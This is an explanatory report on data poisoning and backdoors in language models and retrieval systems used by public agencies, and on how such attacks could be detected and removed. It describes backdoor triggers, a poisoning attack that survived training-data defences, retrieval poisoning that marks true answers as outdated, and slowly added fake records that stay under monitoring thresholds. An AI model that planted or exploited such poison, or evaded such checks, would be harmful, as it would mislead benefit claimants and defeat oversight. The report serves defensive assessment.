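In benefits advice, a refusal is harder to notice than gibberish. Someone who asks about a disability payment and is told the assistant can't help may conclude that the payment doesn't exist and give up. Researchers have built retrieval attacks that cause refusals, but no one has shown a backdoor that makes a model refuse only claimants from one district.

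An intelligence agency might use an AI agent to search files, run programs and draft reports. If the agent had a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, a particular file path in a request could make it run a command that copies or deletes an analyst's documents.

Hershkovitz argues that poisoning could also distort intelligence assessments, financial monitoring and disease surveillance, and that an attacker might keep the effect dormant until a crisis. He offers no experiment on any of these tasks. More usefully, he warns that an analyst who looks up a model's claim may find the same planted falsehood and take it as confirmation, because analysts and language models both learn from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers.

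### Ninety wrong answers a month

A small, targeted error can be hard to see in an agency's statistics. Suppose an assistant answers 50,000 questions a month, 0.2 percent of them on a poisoned topic, and the attack works 90 percent of the time. The number of wrong answers is

50,000 × 0.002 × 0.9 = 90.

If the assistant would otherwise have answered all 90 questions correctly, its accuracy falls by 0.18 percentage points (90 of 50,000 monthly answers). An assistant that normally gets 5 percent of its answers wrong already makes 2,500 errors a month.

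A manager might test the assistant on 500 randomly chosen questions. On average, one of them will concern the poisoned topic, but the chance that none will is

(1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 0.37.

The test therefore misses the topic about 37 percent of the time. The manager would need about 1,500 questions to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

Including one question on the poisoned topic in a 500-question test would not reveal the attack either. The wrong answer would appear alongside about 25 ordinary errors, and chance alone typically shifts measured accuracy by about one percentage point either way, more than five times the effect of the poison. To detect the attack, someone would have to notice that the errors on one topic all give the same wrong answer.

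### How often people catch wrong advice

Agencies often rely on a human to catch what the tests miss. The most relevant experiment is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with four years' experience on average, to answer 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Experts had verified the answer key.

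A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone and answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. The other 94 saw one chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set each chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots (at least 96 percent) scored 76 percent. Those with the least accurate (53 to 73 percent) scored 57 percent, 8 points above the control group.

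On the easy questions, which the control group answered best, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds. If three quarters of caseworkers would answer such a question correctly on their own, only a quarter would do so after a wrong suggestion. At those rates, the 90 poisoned answers would lead caseworkers to pass on about 68 wrong answers, compared with 22 or 23 if they had worked alone.

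These results suggest that a good assistant with one poisoned topic could still make caseworkers more accurate overall in a trial, which would give the agency good reason to keep it.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in one way, because the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, while a caseworker can check the policy manual. But caseworkers would have to suspect an error before checking. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, but those who passed gave broadly similar results. The participants advise applicants and don't decide claims, so government eligibility staff, who know SNAP better, might catch more errors.

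Caseworkers also ignored good advice. They scored only 65 percent on hard questions where the assistant's suggestions were correct. Warning them to trust the assistant less might therefore lead them to reject more correct suggestions as well as more poisoned ones.

Older experiments are more encouraging. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) tested for automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and found none, including among 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The civil servants may have been warier than usual because they took part after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

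The two results are compatible. Officials may well reject advice that conflicts with the evidence in front of them. But someone who reads a poisoned eligibility rule usually has no such evidence, and she asked the assistant because she doesn't know the rule.

There is less evidence on policy officials. The OECD warns that civil servants who use AI to design policy may come to defer to it without enough scrutiny, and says more research is needed. Neither experiment tested whether a reader notices that a briefing has left out one side.

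### Who bears the harm

Applicants bear most of the harm from wrong advice. Someone told an income limit that is too low may never claim, while someone told one that is too high may wait weeks for a refusal or receive money that the agency later demands back. The official who gave the advice loses little, and the supplier may never hear about the error.

Poor records make this worse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) discusses a hypothetical system that ranks people for welfare support. A low income and irregular work history show that a person is vulnerable, but inaccurate data on either can put that person at a severe disadvantage. A planted error in such a record may look like just another late or missing update.

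Harm from poisoning can also be mistaken for an existing inequality. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to the million used to train a cancer-screening system. The system starts to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups. Because those groups already have worse outcomes, nobody investigates until a review years later. A government agency could make the same mistake if refusals rose in a district where they were already common.

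People who depend on benefits seem to be more cautious about using AI to decide claims. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a survey of 987 people in the United States, a fifth of them welfare claimants. Respondents chose between decisions by officials and faster decisions by AI with more wrongful rejections. On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, but claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to let AI decide. A department that consults only the general public may therefore accept a higher risk of wrongful rejection than claimants would.

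### When agencies share a model or dataset

If ten councils use the same assistant and each asks it 50,000 questions a month, the 90 wrong answers a month become 900, or 5,400 over six months. Each council sees only its own share, so it may miss a pattern that would be obvious in the combined records.

Sharing a source between departments also weakens cross-checks. Suppose a housing officer doubts an answer and asks a colleague in another department to try the question. If the two departments use different models and documents, they are unlikely to get the same wrong answer by chance, so agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. Agreement is almost no evidence if both use the same poisoned source, because the poisoning can produce the same wrong answer in each department.

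The error can also remain after the planted document is removed. Staff may have pasted the wrong rule into a letter template, a training slide or a case summary, and another agency may have imported the summary.

Unofficial use of AI makes copies of a wrong output harder to trace. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) compares two US surveys. In October 2023, mayors reported that 2 percent of cities were using AI. In September 2024, more than half of senior government workers in another survey said they used it regularly. Adoption grew quickly between the two dates, and the second survey included federal and state staff while the first covered cities. But the institute also suspects a gap between official and actual use. If a caseworker got a wrong answer through a personal account, the agency has no record of it and can't warn the person she advised.

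### What appeal and correction require

A citizen can appeal only against a decision. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a woman that she must have worked for two years to qualify for a payment, when the rule requires only one. If she applies and an official refuses her, she gets a letter and can challenge the decision. If she believes the assistant and never applies, she has no decision to challenge and may never learn of the mistake.

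*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that people who do apply must be able to understand the main reasons for an adverse decision and correct errors with evidence, and that the agency should not shift too much of this burden to them. A poisoned rule is harder to correct than a wrong personal detail, because an applicant can prove her income with a payslip but has no reason to doubt an official statement of the law.

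Poisoning also affects many people in the same way, so the agency needs to reopen other affected cases after one successful appeal. To find them, it needs a log of each question and answer, the passages the system retrieved, and the model version. These logs reduce privacy because they record what people asked about their health, debts and families. On a public website where nobody signs in, the agency may be able to count the wrong answers but not contact the people who received them.

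Applicants may also have a ground for appeal that doesn't require them to prove poisoning. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli et al.) warns that officials who trust automation blindly risk unlawfully fettering or delegating their discretion, by letting software make decisions the law gave to them. To defend its decisions, an agency would need evidence that staff actually considered them.

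Correcting a model's answer may not correct the decisions that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which software picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's yes-or-no answers. They trained a model on false capitals, then retrained it on the true ones. In direct comparisons, the retrained model preferred the true capital to the false one at least 96 percent of the time, but the software picked the right city in only 10.8 percent of games, less than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. With a model that had never learned the false capitals but had the same retraining, the software was right in 88.4 percent of games.

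The result comes from one model and three training runs, and it depended on how the researchers planted the falsehoods. When they added the false statements alongside the true ones, the retrained model still reached 82.7 percent. Even with these limits, a supplier's assurance that its model now states the correct rule is not enough. The agency would also need to run a sample of affected cases through the repaired system and compare the decisions with those of a person working from the law.

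## Can poisoned data and poisoned models be found and removed?

A poisoned model can still make wrong decisions after it is retrained on the correct facts, so it is better to catch poisoned data before the model learns from it. If developers miss it, someone has to find a backdoor in the finished model. An agency may also have to find a planted passage in its document store or a false row in a table.

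### Filtering text before training

Anomaly detection scores how far each item lies from the rest of the data and removes the outliers. NSA and its partners recommend using it before training and cleaning the data again before every later run that changes the model. Anomaly detection works best on crude poison. Each document in the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues contained several hundred random tokens, so a filter that measures perplexity would probably catch most of them. The same filter would not flag the ordinary prose that Hu and colleagues used to plant a rule.

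False alarms are a problem at web scale. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches all 250 but also flags 0.1 percent of the clean ones. The filter flags about a million documents, of which one in 4,000 is poisoned. A developer can discard them all without losing much data, but cannot read them all to find out whether an attack took place.

Even an imperfect filter makes an attack more expensive. If it removes a fraction r of the poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to plant

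250 / (1 − r).

That is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90 percent and 25,000 if it catches 99 percent. But the formula assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who finds a style that gets past the filter can write all 250 documents in that style.

Some poison may be impossible to filter out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They report that filtering fails even when the defender knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison, and recommend inspecting the trained model as well.

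### Rewriting the training text

Paraphrasing weakens many simpler attacks. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested a more elaborate form of paraphrasing. For each training example, the software retrieves similar examples from a trusted collection and gives them to a language model, which uses them as a guide to rewrite the original. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten examples.

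The tests covered five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack made the model obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The times in the table are for one attack on the largest model and include training and testing.

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
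| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | As the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting with trusted examples did not lower the models' average scores on seven general tests. It also helped against poison that has no trigger. Training on 5,000 examples, 2 percent of them malicious, raised the largest model's score for complying with harmful requests from 2.1 to 72 percent. With rewriting, the score rose only to 33.4 percent.

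However, a backdoor that still works three times in ten is a serious fault. Halloran and Bhatt tested only fine-tuning, and rewriting trillions of tokens of pretraining text would cost far more. The method also removes content that looks harmful, but a false savings limit looks harmless, so the rewriting model would probably copy it. The rewriting model could also change a correct figure, and general tests would be unlikely to show the error.

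### Outnumbering the poison

NSA and its partners also advise developers to add clean data when the poisoned examples are few, so that the clean data will "outnumber" them and the model "forgets" them.

They published this advice in May 2025. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough whether the model trained on 6 billion or 260 billion tokens. The advice should work when there are few poisoned examples and plenty of clean data, but it failed under those conditions. Adding clean data also made little difference in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

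The agencies suggest making the extra data by augmentation, which means creating slightly altered copies of existing examples. This could make the poisoning worse, because a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned will copy those too. If a set contains 30 poisoned examples, making ten variants of every example would add 300 copies of the poisoned ones, many of which might still contain the trigger.

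The advice is sounder for false facts without a trigger, because pages that state the correct income limit compete with pages that state a wrong one. Clean data can also help after a model has been trained, although the agencies write that outnumbering can't help by then. Further training on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated the backdoor in a poisoned Llama model, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training, so a developer can't rely on that either.

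### Slow attacks and sudden honest changes

The agencies offer a rule of thumb that slow changes suggest data drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. They give no data to support it, and it can mislead because an attack can also cause slow changes and drift can cause abrupt ones.

Legitimate changes to data are often abrupt. The agencies' own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. In government, a new benefit rate usually takes effect on a single day, and every record after that date differs from the earlier ones.

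Attacks can also be slow. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists gradual build-up among the known designs for backdoors in language models. In a data lake, an attacker can simply add false records a few at a time. Suppose the insulation fund pays out £10 million every year, and its monitoring software flags any district whose household count rises by more than 5 percent in a year. Adding 500 fictitious households to the northern district's 4,000 at once would be flagged, because it is a 12.5 percent rise. Adding 100 a year for five years would not be flagged, because the annual rise would never exceed 2.5 percent, and the district would gain about £868,000 in total over that time.

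Comparing each count with the count from a fixed year, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the cumulative rise. Real growth would also show up this way, so the authority would need an independent count, such as a census, to check whether the rise was real. The authority can use the speed of a change to help decide what to investigate first, but it still needs to explain slow changes.

### Scanning a finished model

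A scanner looks for a backdoor in a model without seeing its training data. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), has one of the best published results. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

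Thirteen clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters. The method mainly targets a fixed trigger that leads to a fixed output, and it was less reliable on models that write insecure code, where the output varies.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The investigator has the model's parameters and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one.

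Three methods that search for a backdoor's trigger by following the model's gradients never found it. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, strings that make many models answer requests they would normally refuse. A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor itself was effective. It added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the bad behaviour appeared.

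However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list, whereas a real investigator would have to guess it. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, which is feasible, but a three-token trigger could be any of about 14 trillion sequences. They also used 10 percent poisoned data in most of their models, far more than an attacker could plant on the web. They did find that some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful warning sign.

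An investigator may get close to a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a trigger built around the word "deployment". The paper's detection method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. Those phrases would give an investigator a good clue, but one who tested only them would see normal answers.

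Some triggers are not strings that a scanner could list. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was spread over several parts of a conversation, and other work in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. An agency could scan a model of the second kind, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning it on the agency's files.

### Watching a model's internal activity

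Another approach is to monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and raise an alarm when a backdoor becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors called linear probes scored above 99 percent AUROC in tests on deliberately backdoored models. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen prompt containing the trigger a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of these probes did not require knowledge of the trigger.

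A probe with such a high score can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 90 of an assistant's 50,000 monthly questions activate a backdoor, and the probe catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Staff would receive about 86 correct alarms and 499 false ones each month. Halloran and Bhatt also cite a 2025 study that found this kind of detection is brittle and depends heavily on how much poisoned data the model was trained on.

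*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But disabling a feature that detects the trigger didn't always stop the behaviour, so a feature that reveals the backdoor doesn't necessarily cause it. Disabling certain other features did suppress the behaviour. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, which an agency would not.

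A detector can also miss a trigger because it looks for the wrong sign. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a Latin trigger that a model's developers had planted in pretraining as a harmless test. In the model's middle layers, the trigger's signal was separate from the activity that normally represents the text's language. A defence that searched those layers for signs of French would have missed it.

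### Removing what a model has learned

Deleting a poisoned document from the training set does not change a model already trained on it. Each training step adjusts parameters that all the documents share, and the next step starts from the adjusted values, so the document's effect has no single location in the model. The only sure way to remove that effect is to train the model again without the document, which requires finding the document and paying for another training run.

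Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the finished model. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", describes tests in which Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) gave these methods only poisoned examples to forget. The methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour across several attacks and types of model.

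In practice, investigators usually find only part of the poisoned data. *Potion* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark of poison removal in which leading unlearning methods failed, except for one that had limited success but severely damaged the model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when its internal activity is disturbed, improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers were unknown. The result applies to particular models and a defined threat, so a supplier that used the method would still have to show that it worked against the fault a customer had found.

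### Filtering retrieved passages

A planted document in a retrieval system is much easier to remove, because the model never learned it. Once staff delete it and rebuild the index, the system can no longer retrieve it. Finding it is difficult. Of the 56 works mainly about defences that Xu and colleagues classified, only four mainly protect the document store, compared with 42 attacks on it. They also warn that many filters look for unusual text, while newer attacks use fluent passages that fit in with the rest of the store.

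The filter that Munir and colleagues built, TRIS, sits between the retrieval software and the language model, so an agency could add it without changing either. It has three steps:

1. A second embedding model groups the retrieved passages by similarity, and the filter keeps the largest group.
2. The filter removes any passage whose opening closely matches the question, because many planted passages begin by repeating it.
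3. If the first two steps disagree about a passage, a language model compares it with what it already believes. The filter removes the passage if it strongly contradicts that belief and shows no sign of a genuine update.

With 50 passages retrieved per question, TRIS cut the attack success rate from 67, 87 and 64 percent to 3, 14 and 4 percent on the three question collections. The share of correct answers with TRIS was 2, 16 and 6 percentage points lower than without an attack. The largest drop, from 74 to 58 percent, was on questions that require combining several facts. Munir and colleagues attribute it to the third step, which removed evidence the model needed, but the attacks that still succeeded probably account for some of it.

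The filter was less effective against attackers who knew about it and reworded the question. They succeeded 32 percent of the time on the first collection. Applying the third step to every question cut their success rate to 15 percent but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

Official documents could cause further trouble. FAQ pages often begin with a question, so the second step might discard them. When a benefit rate changes, the correct new figure contradicts what the model learned in training. The third step makes an exception for genuine updates, but a planted note announcing a new savings limit might also qualify.

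### Four retrieval systems under the same attack

The way a system uses its passages may matter as much as the filter. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared four designs in May 2026, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini:

- **Standard retrieval** gives the model the top ten passages once.
- **An agent** can search again, reword its search and open documents before it answers.
- **Multi-agent debate** gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies discuss their answers, and a further copy combines them.
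- **A recursive language model** receives all the passages from every relevant article, typically about 2,600. It writes code to search and compare them, and calls itself on smaller parts.

Korn used 921 factual questions and planted one false passage for each. In one test, the passage stated the wrong answer. In the other, which used CorruptRAG, the passage also described the correct answer as out of date. Each attack success rate covers only the questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

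| System | Correct answers without an attack | Success of plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Multi-agent debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The plain passage is a reasonable proxy for an outdated or mistaken document, so the agent may suit an agency concerned mainly with ordinary errors. Against a skilled attacker, the agent still failed on more than four in ten questions, and 63 percent of its wrong answers repeated some of the attacker's wording about outdated sources. It took 11 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for standard retrieval.

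The recursive model resisted CorruptRAG best but took about 80 seconds per question. Korn can't tell whether it did so because it reasoned better or because it saw many more honest passages. In the CorruptRAG paper, retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference, which suggests that extra passages alone may not be enough, though 2,600 is far more than 30. The debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4 percent of questions even without an attack. Korn's version differs from the original, so this result is weak evidence against debate in general.

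The systems rarely gave the right answer while also telling the user that the sources disagreed. Under the CorruptRAG attack, a language model used as a judge found such warnings in 7.5 to 21.6 percent of responses, and about half of those judgements were probably wrong.

These results come from one model and one collection of short questions. Korn also kept only questions for which a correct passage ranked in the top ten, and many searches of a government store would not return a correct passage that high. Even so, all the systems except the debate version were about equally accurate in normal use, so a buyer couldn't use an ordinary accuracy test to find out which was easiest to fool.

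### Tracing an answer to a passage

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that checks passages before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the model's readiness to give an answer. If the same influential words appear in several passages, TRACE raises an alarm and shows those words, which are often the attacker's false answer.

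At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90 percent of attacks on nearly all of the six models. Another setting kept false alarms below 10 percent but detected a smaller share of attacks. A balanced setting detected about 88 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions.

False alarms rose to 39 percent when at least three honest passages supported the same answer, though only 17 questions tested this. Official pages should agree on a savings limit, so an agency could expect many false alarms. TRACE would probably also miss an attack that uses a single planted passage, because nothing would recur across passages.

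RAGForensics, an older tool, starts from a suspect answer and looks for the passages that support it. Chen and colleagues found that it detected 85 to 99 percent of attacks. The tool suits an agency that has just received a complaint, provided the agency logged which passages the model used. Staff can also search without special software by removing one passage at a time and asking the question again. This identifies a single planted passage, but if there are two, removing either one may leave the wrong answer unchanged.

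### Restoring a data lake

Many data lakes keep earlier versions of each table for a limited period, so staff can undo a bad change by restoring one. Suppose the contractor's 500 fictitious households entered the register in February and an inspector discovers them in June. Restoring the January version would remove them, along with four months of legitimate additions and corrections. If each row is labeled with its source file, staff can delete only the contractor's rows.

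Deleting a false record is not enough if the software has already merged it with a real one. For example, if a false form replaced a woman's correct income, deleting the form leaves the wrong income in the merged record. Staff have to rerun the cleaning and matching from the raw layer without the form. The append-only ledger that NSA and its partners recommend would still hold the correct income.

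Next, staff have to find everything that used the bad record. A lineage record lets them trace it from the contractor's file to the cleaned table, the district summary, the funding decision, the assistant's search index and any model trained on the register. The lineage record usually doesn't cover use outside the organisation, so if another agency downloaded the summary in March, someone has to tell that agency.

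Then the authority can recompute its decisions. With the false households removed, the southern district is owed about £286,000. For decisions about individuals, staff need the rules and the other data as they stood on the original date. They should first rerun each case with the original inputs. If that doesn't reproduce the original decision, something other than the false record has changed, and comparing that decision with the corrected result would be misleading. Recomputing can't show how to compensate someone who went without heating.

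How easily a false record's effect can be removed depends on how the model uses the data. Alparslan's tabular foundation models take the table as input for each prediction, so deleting a false row removes its effect from the next one. An agency can usually retrain a small fraud-scoring model on the corrected table in minutes or hours. A large language model trained on the same false record would still be affected by it until the developer retrained the model or found an unlearning method that worked.

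### What the agency and the supplier can each do

| Task | The agency | The supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source of a wrong answer | Search its own documents, tables and logs | Search the training data |
| Look for a backdoor | Scan an open-weight model, or test a hosted one with questions | Scan a hosted model and monitor its activations |
| Remove the poison | Delete passages, restore tables and rebuild the index | Retrain the model or try unlearning |
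| Limit the harm meanwhile | Block the topic and review past cases | Withdraw the model version and warn other customers |

An agency can make its own tests more useful by choosing questions about its most important rules, since a random sample easily misses a poisoned topic. For example, it could write a question about each of 300 rules, word each question three ways, and run all 900 whenever the model or the documents change. These tests would catch a false rule that the model gives to everyone, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the questions.

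The agency can also locate the fault by asking the same question with retrieval switched off. If the error disappears, the retrieved documents are the likely cause, and agency staff can remove them. If the error remains, the model probably learned it in training. The agency can then give the assistant the correct rule with every question on that topic, but only the supplier can look for the training text that caused the error.
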